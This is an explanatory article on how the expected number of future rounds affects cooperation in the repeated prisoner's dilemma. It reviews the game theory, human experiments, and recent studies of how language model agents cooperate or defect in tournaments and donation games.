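# The shadow of the future and cooperation among language model agents

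## How an expected future can make cooperation pay

The shadow of the future is the influence that expected future dealings have on a choice made now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the example that people tip more generously at a restaurant near home than at one far away. They probably do so because they expect to go back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the idea exact. When the chance of meeting again is high enough, cooperation can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about their own gain.

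Since 2023, researchers have asked whether this holds for agents built on large language models. A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. A language model agent is such a model set up so that its outputs are treated as actions. It receives a description of its situation, makes a choice, and receives the result before its next choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists business decisions, commerce between agents and financial trading among the settings where such agents are making progress. The same two agents may well meet more than once in any of these settings.

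The findings so far conflict. Some researchers find that models cooperate more when they expect more rounds, some conclude that training matters far more than the expected number of rounds, and others have seen long interactions deteriorate into retaliation. Much of the argument depends on one small game and a few results about it, most of which are decades older than the models.

### The game played once

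In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like this at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name. In the story, two prisoners in separate cells can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect).

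Four payoffs define the game. T (temptation) goes to a player who defects on a cooperator, R (reward) to each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) to each when both defect, and S (the "sucker's" payoff) to a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used them when they had language models play the game in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*.

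| A player's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. When both players reason this way, each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. The recent language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout in one-off games like this.

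Most treatments also require that 2R exceed T + S. With the usual payoffs, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

### Repetition and the cooperation threshold

Now the same two players may meet again. After each round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 0.5, four when it is 0.75, and ten when it is 0.9. The mathematics barely changes if the game is certain to go on and δ is instead the value a player places on a point in the next round, as a fraction of the value of a point in this one.

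In a repeated game a player chooses a strategy, a full plan for what to do after every possible history. One of the simplest is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose the partner follows it. A player who cooperates throughout earns R in every round, and since each round is only δ times as likely to happen as the one before, the expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

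A player who defects in the first round collects T once and P from then on, for a total of

T + δP/(1 − δ).

It is enough to compare these two plans. As long as nobody has defected, each round looks exactly like the first, so if defecting does not pay at the start it never will. And once the partner has turned to permanent defection, the best reply is to defect as well. Cooperation therefore holds when

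R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the cooperation threshold, δ*. With the customary payoffs it is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 3/0.1 = 30 points, while defecting is worth 5 + 0.9/0.1 = 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth only 4 points and defecting about 5.33. The threshold is δ = 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points today (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3), so it has no advantage once the expected number of later rounds reaches one, which happens at δ = 0.5.

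Grim trigger punishes defection as harshly as any strategy can in this game, so it gives the lowest δ at which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting permanently, neither can do better by returning to cooperation alone.

Gentler strategies need a higher δ to sustain cooperation. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against such a player, a partner could defect in every second round and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation beats this only when δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds with the customary payoffs. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first, which had a fixed number of rounds; the second drew 62 entries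 and used a continuation probability of 0.99654. It is doubtful how far the result generalizes, since Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's later evolutionary simulation to its restricted set of strategies. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the incentives of a game with a fixed end, cooperation could flourish for long stretches but defectors eventually wiped it out.

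Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two can keep retaliating against each other indefinitely. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this. A player using it repeats the last move after earning T or R and switches after earning P or S. After an accidental defection, both players defect in the next round, earn P, and return to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that the strategy did better than tit-for-tat in simulations with random errors and mutation. It does poorly against a partner who always defects, because it cooperates every second round and earns S each time.

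### Cooperating with an unknown partner

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that a player is certain the partner is playing grim trigger. A player facing a stranger can't be certain of this, and one who cooperates with a partner who defects in every round loses P − S in the first round. The threshold doesn't account for this loss, because S does not appear in δ*.

Game theorists handle the uncertainty with a notion called risk dominance. Reduce the choice to two strategies, grim trigger and permanent defection, and suppose the partner is equally likely to be using either. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better reply to this coin flip. The four possible totals are:

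| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses grim trigger | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| Player always defects | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Add up each row and compare. The terms in δP/(1 − δ) cancel, leaving (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this comes to 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, two players who trust each other can sustain cooperation, but a player with no idea what the other will do is better off defecting.

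The same four totals also determine how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. At δ = 0.5 the player must be certain. The required probability falls to 50% at δ = 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and about 6% at 0.9. A longer expected future makes the possible loss from cooperating first smaller relative to the possible gain, and on this account that matters as much as the threat of punishment.

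### What the folk theorem leaves open

Passing either threshold does not make cooperation the predicted outcome. According to the folk theorem, a general result that circulated among game theorists before anyone was credited with it, sufficiently patient players can sustain many different outcomes. Any division of payoffs can be the average result of some equilibrium if the game can produce it and it gives each player more than the others could hold them down to. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version for two players, in which the players would want to carry out every punishment they threaten.

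In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is P, since a player can always secure at least that much by defecting. Mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, is well above the floor, but so are many less attractive arrangements. For example, two players might both cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds one defects and the other cooperates. The favoured player averages about 4 points and the other about 1.5. If any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection, then at δ = 0.9 the exploited player still does best to comply. Even when deviating is most tempting, complying is worth about 15.8 points and deviating 14. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium at every δ, however close to one, because neither gains by cooperating alone.

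So the theory does little to predict which equilibrium a given pair will reach. A long shadow of the future makes both cooperation and exploitation under threat possible. Mutual defection at δ = 0.9 is also consistent with game theory, though the agents earn far fewer points than they would by cooperating.

### When the players know the last round

All of this depends on there always being some chance of another round. In a game with a known horizon, the number of rounds is fixed and announced in advance. In the last round, the players can't be rewarded or punished later, so they defect as they would in a one-shot game. In the round before it, they know that the last round will bring defection whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so two fully rational players defect from start to finish,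 whether the game has ten rounds or ten thousand. The argument holds even if the game has only a maximum length rather than an exact one, provided that both players know the maximum, know that the other knows it, and so on.

The steps of backward induction differ in how much they assume. As Pal and colleagues point out, defecting in the final round is best whatever a player believes about the partner. Defecting in the first of ten rounds is best only if each player is sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of this too, and so on through many levels. The argument also requires a player who has just seen nine rounds of mutual cooperation to keep believing that the partner reasons strictly by backward induction, though that cooperation ought to weaken the belief.

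Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player is enough to stop backward induction from ruling out cooperation. Call the players Row and Column, and let Column think there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Suppose that Row is in fact a calculating player. The first time Row departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns the truth, and by backward induction both defect to the end. With many rounds left, Row would lose more from this than the couple of points gained by departing, so Row imitates tit-for-tat. Column risks only one bad round by cooperating until Row first defects, and would get R in every remaining round if Row can only play tit-for-tat. So Column cooperates too, even while strongly suspecting that Row is a calculating player.

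Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds containing any defection stays below a ceiling that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the usual payoffs and q = 0.1, their formula implies that nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain, in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. In a game of 1,000 rounds, that means cooperation through at least the first 937. They note that the bound is loose, so cooperation may break down much later.

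Whether doubt can sustain cooperation depends on what the players suspect. If each suspects only that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, cooperating until near the end and defecting from the start are both equilibria. If only one player has that suspicion, defection throughout is the only equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can approximate any outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless game by choosing a suitable form of irrationality for the players to suspect, however small its probability. The reputation argument can therefore explain cooperation in a game with a known end, but its predictions depend on correctly guessing what the players suspect. Andreoni and Miller tested the argument directly on human subjects in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor.

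Uncertainty about when the game will end can support cooperation, as can uncertainty about the partner. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

### What people do

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports an experiment designed to test whether a chance of further rounds matters in practice, beyond the number of rounds. The subjects were 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played anonymously through computers for real money. In half of the sessions, someone publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with the probability of continuing, δ, set at 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other half, subjects knew that they would play exactly one, two or four rounds, which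 are the expected lengths of the dice games. Nobody met the same partner in more than one game, and the matching prevented subjects from indirectly influencing their future partners. The cooperation rate is the share of choices that were cooperative, excluding each subject's first three games under a given rule. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reprints the averages beside results from repeating the design with language models.

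| Continuation probability | Cooperation rate | Known horizon | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 9% | 1 round | 10% |
| δ = 0.5 | 27% | 2 rounds | 10% |
| δ = 0.75 | 38% | 4 rounds | 21% |

Comparing games in the same row of the table separates the effect of the shadow of the future from that of game length. Players who expected four rounds cooperated nearly twice as often when the game could continue past the fourth round as when it was certain to end there. The rates were 46% and 35% in the first round, and 35% and 11% in the fourth. The 11% is about the rate in one-shot games, as it should be if people see that a final round has no future. The 35% in the first round of the fixed-length games is much harder to reconcile with backward induction. However, average cooperation in those games fell with practice, from 32% to 21% over ten games.

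Dal Bó also varied the payoffs. T was 100 points and S was 10 throughout, but some sessions had R = 65 and P = 35 while others had R = 75 and P = 45. The formula gives a δ* of 0.54 for the first version and 0.45 for the second, so at δ = 0.5 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second, so people were clearly responding to something close to the threshold. Risk dominance may explain why cooperation was still low in the second version, since this stricter condition requires a δ of at least 0.67 in both.

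One experiment with two sets of payoffs cannot properly separate the two thresholds. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data of 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the opening round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% where it could not. When the same data were split by risk dominance, 56% cooperated where cooperation was the safer choice and 16% where it was not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not the safer choice, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games.

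Meeting the higher threshold did not guarantee high cooperation either. At δ = 0.875, first-round cooperation ranged from 30% to 86% depending on the payoffs, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates only where cooperating was worth the risk even with a small chance that the partner would cooperate. Most of the play they reviewed fits one of three simple strategies: permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift did well in simulations but was never common among people.

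Apart from the payoffs and δ, experience affected cooperation more than any other factor. For one standard set of payoffs, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 is estimated to increase first-round cooperation by some 13 percentage points in a subject's first repeated game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. People seem to learn the value of a long future by playing several repeated games and seeing how often strangers cooperate. This complicates comparisons with language models, because the familiar human figures come mostly from practised players. A model that starts each game with no record of earlier ones is closer to a beginner, and human beginners respond only weakly to δ.

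## The view that models cooperate more when they expect more rounds

On the most favourable view, language models do not need to learn the value of a long future by playing repeated games, as people do, because their training data includes decades of writing on such games. A model whose prompt states the chance of another round, δ, could work out whether cooperation pays and act on the answer. Cooperation should then be common when δ is well above the threshold and rare when δ is below it.

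### Tournaments with different chances of another round

The most direct evidence comes from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, in which Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in evolutionary tournaments, where successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. Each main tournament started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, a suspicious version of it that opens by defecting, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, random choice, and a "Bayesian" program that guessed the opponent's strategy and played the best reply.

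Every agent played every other, for a total of 276 matches, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each strategy's number of copies was then multiplied by the square of the ratio between its score per move and the average strategy's. A strategy scoring 20% above average would go from two copies to 2.88, which rounds to three. A tournament had five such phases.

Before each move, a model received the rules, the payoffs, the probability that the match would end after the current round, and up to 20 past moves from that match. It also received instructions to maximize its total score and to give a short rationale before its choice. The stopping probability was 10%, 25% or 75%, so the continuation probability δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The two higher values of δ are above both the cooperation threshold (0.5) and the point where cooperation becomes risk dominant (0.6), while 0.25 is below both.

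| Cooperation rate | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google, older) | 63% | 47% | not run |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI, older) | 81% | 80% | not run |

Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly followed the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament with the shortest expected future, where it had died out by the third phase. The only survivors of that tournament were Gemini, with 16 copies, and suspicious tit-for-tat, with eight. Even in the study that best supports this view, only one company's models clearly responded to the expected number of rounds.

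Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated a "strategic fingerprint" for each model, which is its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

| Previous round | Gemini 2.5 Flash at δ = 0.9 / 0.75 / 0.25 | GPT-4o mini at δ = 0.9 / 0.75 / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.2% / 98.1% / 0% | 99.2% / 99.5% / 100% |
| Model cooperated, partner defected | 3.4% / 1.7% / 0% | 15.5% / 18.5% / 16.7% |
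| Model defected, partner cooperated | 20.2% / 12.8% / 0% | 33.3% / 55.9% / no cases |
| Both defected | 8.3% / 12.2% / 0% | 8.9% / 16.0% / no cases |

At δ = 0.9 and 0.75, Gemini almost always continued mutual cooperation and almost never forgave a defection. At 0.25 it never cooperated after the opening round, even when both players had just cooperated. GPT-4o mini's reactions changed much less with δ. It cooperated 96% of the time at δ = 0.25, but its cooperation was conditional, because it usually retaliated when a partner exploited it and the match went on.

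### Opening moves and changing opponents

Matches at δ = 0.25 are so short that about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about a tenth at δ = 0.9. A model that always opens by cooperating, and defects only in retaliation, will therefore have a higher average cooperation rate in short matches even if its policy never changes. This alone may explain GPT-4o mini's rise from 87% to 96%.

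The change in the population is a more serious problem for the Gemini result. By the fourth phase at δ = 0.25, the only agents left were Gemini and suspicious tit-for-tat, so a model that copied its opponents would have defected too. First-phase cooperation rates would help, since every main tournament began with the same mix of classic strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros give rates only for whole tournaments, but they have released the move-by-move logs.

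Even without those rates, the population can't explain the 2%. Gemini's fingerprint shows no cooperation after the opening round, so the 2% must come entirely from opening moves, and Gemini must have cooperated in only about 3% of its opening moves. Opponents could not have influenced those moves, because the models carried no memory from one match to the next and the prompt did not describe the other agents. Gemini therefore had the same information before an opening move in the last phase as in the first.

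The smaller drop in Gemini's cooperation rate, from 85% to 77%, is much weaker evidence because its opponents also differed. At δ = 0.9, the random agent and one that alternated its moves died out, which left Gemini with more cooperative opponents. At δ = 0.75, the population did not change. In another tournament at δ = 0.9, where most of the agents were language models, Gemini cooperated 93% of the time. Changing the opponents while keeping δ fixed therefore changed its cooperation rate by about as much as lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.75.

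Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. This mainly weakens the evidence about which strategies survive, because a strategy that gets lucky in an early phase has more copies in the next. Gemini's near-total defection at δ = 0.25 is less affected, because it recurred over many separate matches. The programmed limit of 30 rounds is also a minor issue, since fewer than 5% of matches at δ = 0.9 would reach it and it shortens the average match there from 10 rounds to about 9.6.

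The choice of models is a more serious limitation. All were small and inexpensive, and they are now old. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o mini cannot, so the difference between them may have little to do with how the companies generally train their models.

Three values of δ also cannot show that Gemini was responding to the threshold itself. A model that defects whenever the match will probably end after the current round would behave the same way. Testing values just above and below 0.5 would help to separate the two explanations, as would changing the payoffs, which Dal Bó did to move the threshold in his experiment with students.

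*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested more closely spaced values of δ, but no low ones, varying it from 0.70 to 0.95 in a repeated trust game where players can reciprocate or betray each other. Most models earned the most per round at about δ = 0.925, or 13 expected rounds, and cooperation was near its highest there. Beyond that point, a longer future helped some models and hurt others. For those models, cooperation increased with the expected number of rounds only up to a point.

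### What the models wrote about time

The tournaments produced 31,949 written rationales. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a random tenth of them according to whether they mentioned the time horizon, explicitly or implicitly. The two classifiers agreed in 84% of cases. Where they agreed, Google's models had mentioned the horizon in 65% of their rationales at δ = 0.9, 55% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.25. For OpenAI's models the figures were 58%, 43% and 30%, the last of them based on only ten rationales. At 0.9 and 0.75 these figures combine each company's older and newer models. (The paper's overall figures of 94% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI's models are hard to square with this breakdown.)

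In the sample from the δ = 0.25 tournament, Gemini mentioned the horizon 146 times and cooperated in only one of those cases. In that case, it had miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33. Four rounds is the expected length at δ = 0.75, where cooperating can make sense, so the error suggests that the calculation affected the choice.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model's written rationale is its decision process. The models wrote their reasons before their moves, so the text could have influenced the moves. But the reasons and moves could also be correlated because the same prompt produced both, and one revealing mistake is not much evidence. Editing the rationale and checking whether the move changed would be a better test.

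A model can also mention the horizon and still not respond to it sensibly. In one rationale, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often ignore later rounds altogether, calculating the expected payoff of a single round and defecting on that basis. By contrast, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that in ten-round games, the reasoning of Google's later Gemini 3 models often mentions trust and reputation until round nine and turns to defection in round ten.

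### Reputation and a stated discount factor

The expected future can also matter when partners never meet again, if future partners hear what happened. This is reputation, or indirect reciprocity. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game, in which a donor could give up 1 point so that the recipient got 5, or do nothing. Nine agents played 36 rounds, in which each met every other agent once and was the donor four times. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read these messages before choosing.

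The prompt described a game without end and gave a discount factor, which is the name for δ when it measures how much a player values later points. Suppose that donors help anyone with a clean record and refuse everyone else. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, so a donor who helps can expect

−1 + 5δ − δ² + 5δ³ − … = (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing, now or later. Helping is therefore worthwhile when δ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues tested one value of δ below this threshold and two above it.

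| Cooperation rate | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Classed as reasoning-focused* | | | |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| *Classed as chat models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
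| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |

Average cooperation rose from 14% to 70% and then 85% among the reasoning-focused models, and from 50% to 63% and then 87% among the chat models. The main difference is that the reasoning-focused models mostly stopped cooperating when it no longer benefited them. DeepSeek-V3.1, which appears in both groups, allows a cleaner comparison. At δ = 0.1, it never cooperated with thinking on but did so 27% of the time with thinking off. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost regardless of δ, much as it had in the tournaments. The intermediate figures are imprecise, since each comes from five runs of 36 decisions, and several have standard errors of about 20 percentage points or more.

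Another result supports the idea that the stronger models were working out incentives. When Zhu and colleagues removed the public messages but kept δ at 0.99, all four reasoning-focused models defected every time. This was the correct response, because future partners could no longer reward cooperation. GPT-4o mini still cooperated 36% of the time.

The other comparison used a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and public messages. Every game lasted ten rounds, but the prompt described it either as exactly ten rounds long or as endless. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode cooperated 1% of the time when the game was described as ten rounds long and 100% of the time when it was described as endless. The rates for o4-mini were 5% and 95%.

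However, the prompts made the calculation easier. They described the agent as rational, self-interested and far-sighted, told it to ask whether deviating would raise its total payoff, and asked it to justify its choice as part of an equilibrium. Removing the equilibrium instructions made no real difference to o4-mini or to DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode at δ = 0.99. But Zhu and colleagues do not report the same check at 0.1 or 0.5, so it is unclear whether the models would have stopped cooperating at low values of δ without those instructions.

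Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, found that reputation mechanisms worked better when δ was lower, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. When the same partners met repeatedly, δ made little difference. The results of Zhu and colleagues may therefore depend on their prompts, their choice of models or the use of written gossip.

A discount factor also differs from a real chance of another round. The donation games lasted 36 rounds whatever discount factor the prompt gave, so a low one told the agent to care less about later points but did not shorten the game. A model that defects at δ = 0.1 has shown that it can work out how this instruction should change its play. This is a weaker finding than showing that it adapts to short relationships.

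The two also differ in what an agent can learn during play. Reaching round 20 is no surprise in a game with a discount factor of 0.1, but if each round had only a 10% chance of being followed by another, reaching round 20 would be almost impossible, and an agent that got there should stop believing the stated probability. Payne and Alloui-Cros did end matches at random, so their models actually faced short games. But because those models remembered nothing from earlier matches, they too knew the odds mainly from the prompt.

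### A proof that reasoning agents approach equilibrium

The experiments cover a few dozen rounds at most. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks where play ends up if the game goes on indefinitely. "Zero-shot" means that the agents receive no special training for the game. Kang starts from a 1993 theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Roughly, if players update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule and always choose the best reply to those beliefs, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out what happens.

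Language models do not reliably choose the best reply, partly because they produce their answers by random sampling. Kang therefore assumes a looser procedure, in which the agent assigns a probability to each of a finite list of strategies its partner might be using and updates these probabilities after every round. The agent draws one strategy at random according to the probabilities and follows the plan that would be best against it.

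Acting on a single draw has a cost, because the draw may be wrong. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kang proves that the expected loss is at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the listed strategies. This is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With two candidates at 50% each, the bound is 0.5. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. As the agent becomes surer of its partner's strategy, random sampling matters less and less.

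The theorem assumes that the same game repeats forever and that each agent sees all past moves. The partner's true strategy must be on the list with a probability above zero, a condition known as a "grain of truth". Over time, the agent's beliefs must settle on that strategy or on others that would lead to the same payoffs whatever the agent does next. The agent must also carry out its chosen plan. A technical condition excludes certain games, but not the prisoner's dilemma.

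Under these conditions, play almost surely gets as close as one likes to some Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays that close. Kang extends the result to agents that must learn their payoffs from noisy private observations.

The grain of truth assumption is demanding because the partner is learning too. Its strategy includes how it updates its beliefs and draws from a list, and a short list of simple strategies such as tit-for-tat may well not contain anything so complicated.

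Even if every assumption holds, the theorem only partly supports the view that a longer future brings more cooperation. It implies that such agents cannot keep cooperating indefinitely when δ is below the threshold. Above the threshold, it allows cooperation but does not predict it, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium and counts equally as success. The theorem also sets no limit on how long learning may take. If δ is the actual probability of another round and equals 0.25, most matches end after one round, which leaves no time to learn about the partner.

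Kang also ran simulations in which copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, played each other. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with δ = 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma, play in rounds 190 to 200 was always consistent with some equilibrium, but both mutual defection and mutual cooperation counted as equilibrium play.

In a stricter test, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. When the model chose its moves directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off, the players never cooperated in those late rounds. Asking it to predict the partner's next move before choosing did not help. The players cooperated 99.5% of the time when the model had to identify the partner's likely strategy and a planning procedure then compared the long-run payoffs of different replies. For this model, a long future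 and an encouraging prompt were not enough without a step that calculated the value of later rounds. Kang used the same δ throughout, so the simulations do not show whether a higher value would have increased cooperation.

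## The view that training, not the horizon, decides how much a model cooperates

In both the tournaments and the donation games, GPT-4o mini kept cooperating whether or not later rounds counted for much. Results like this suggest that a model's level of cooperation comes mostly from its training. Companies first train a model to predict text from a vast collection (pretraining). They then train it to give the kind of answer they want (post-training), first with example answers and then with ratings or automatic scores. On this view, training gives each model a habitual way of treating partners, and a line in the prompt about the length of the game barely changes it. If so, knowing which models two agents run on should help more in predicting whether they will cooperate than knowing how often they will meet.

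### Recovering a whole strategy

Such a habit is hard to infer from a record of play, because the record also depends on the partner. A model that punishes every defection, for example, looks harsher the more its partner defects. Pal and colleagues therefore asked models what they would do in each possible situation. Their prompt gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, labelled the two options L and R, and avoided any wording that would identify the game. They told the model that the interaction would last "several rounds" and that its final reward would equal its total points. They then either announced the first round or reported one of the four possible results of the previous round, and asked for a single letter. Each model answered each of these five questions 50 times.

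| Cooperation rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model cooperated, partner defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Model defected, partner cooperated | 100% | 2% | 0% | 54% | 98% |
| Both defected | 100% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 56% |

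The five rates in a column fully specify the strategy of a player who sees only the previous round, so they are enough to calculate how the model would fare against any partner, including kinds it has never played against.

GPT-4o's column shows grim trigger, since it cooperates only if nobody defected in the previous round. Claude's shows Forgiver, which defects in the round after being exploited and otherwise cooperates. Gemini's shows a noisy win-stay, lose-shift, and GPT-5's is between that and Forgiver. Llama's is close to generous tit-for-tat, which copies the partner but sometimes cooperates after a defection. The five models differ in what they do after a defection, but in a long enough game each would settle into full cooperation with a copy of itself.

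A calculating player would not play Forgiver at every value of δ. Against Forgiver, a partner who always defects earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, while one who always cooperates earns 3 every round. The long-run averages are equal, but the defector gets the 5 first and so ends up ahead by 2/(1 + δ) points in expectation. That is about one point on top of 300 at δ = 0.99, but 1.33 points on top of 6 at δ = 0.5. Against the defector, the Forgiver player gets 0, 1, 0, 1 instead of the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation would bring. So the shorter the expected game, the stronger the partner's incentive to exploit a Forgiver, relative to the total payoff from cooperating.

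The method has two weaknesses. Pal and colleagues set most of the models to give nearly the same answer each time, so 50 identical answers to one prompt don't show that a model would answer a reworded prompt the same way. A model may also behave differently when the prompt includes more of the game's history. Claude always cooperated when told only that both players had just cooperated, but it defected all 50 times when the prompt added that its partner had exploited it in the round before that.

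### Stating the chance of another round

To test the effect of the horizon, Pal and colleagues added one line giving the probability that the interaction would end after each round. The four probabilities they used correspond to δ values of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Most of the answers that changed concerned the first round or play after a defection.

| Cooperation rate | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
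|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first round | 98% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after mutual defection | 48% | 64% | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | 86% | 84% | 78% | 18% |
| GPT-5, after mutual defection | 100% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, after mutual defection | 34% | 34% | 60% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, after mutual defection | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after mutual defection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

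Claude played Forgiver at every value. Llama played grim trigger at every value, although it had been more forgiving when the prompt mentioned no probability. GPT-4o varied without a clear direction. Only Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the future shortened, and they were also the two reasoning models in the group. (A second set of figures in the paper differs for Gemini and GPT-4o. There, Gemini's first-round rate falls only to 46%, and GPT-4o's rates after mutual defection are 82%, 26%, 54% and 56%. The overall pattern is the same.)

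Even GPT-5's response to δ would be hard to notice in practice. It opened with cooperation at least 98% of the time at every δ and always continued mutual cooperation, so the horizon affected only how readily it returned to cooperation after a defection. If each model had played a copy of itself, δ would have had almost no visible effect in four of the five models. This is not necessarily a mistake, because none of the four δ values is below the cooperation threshold for these payoffs.

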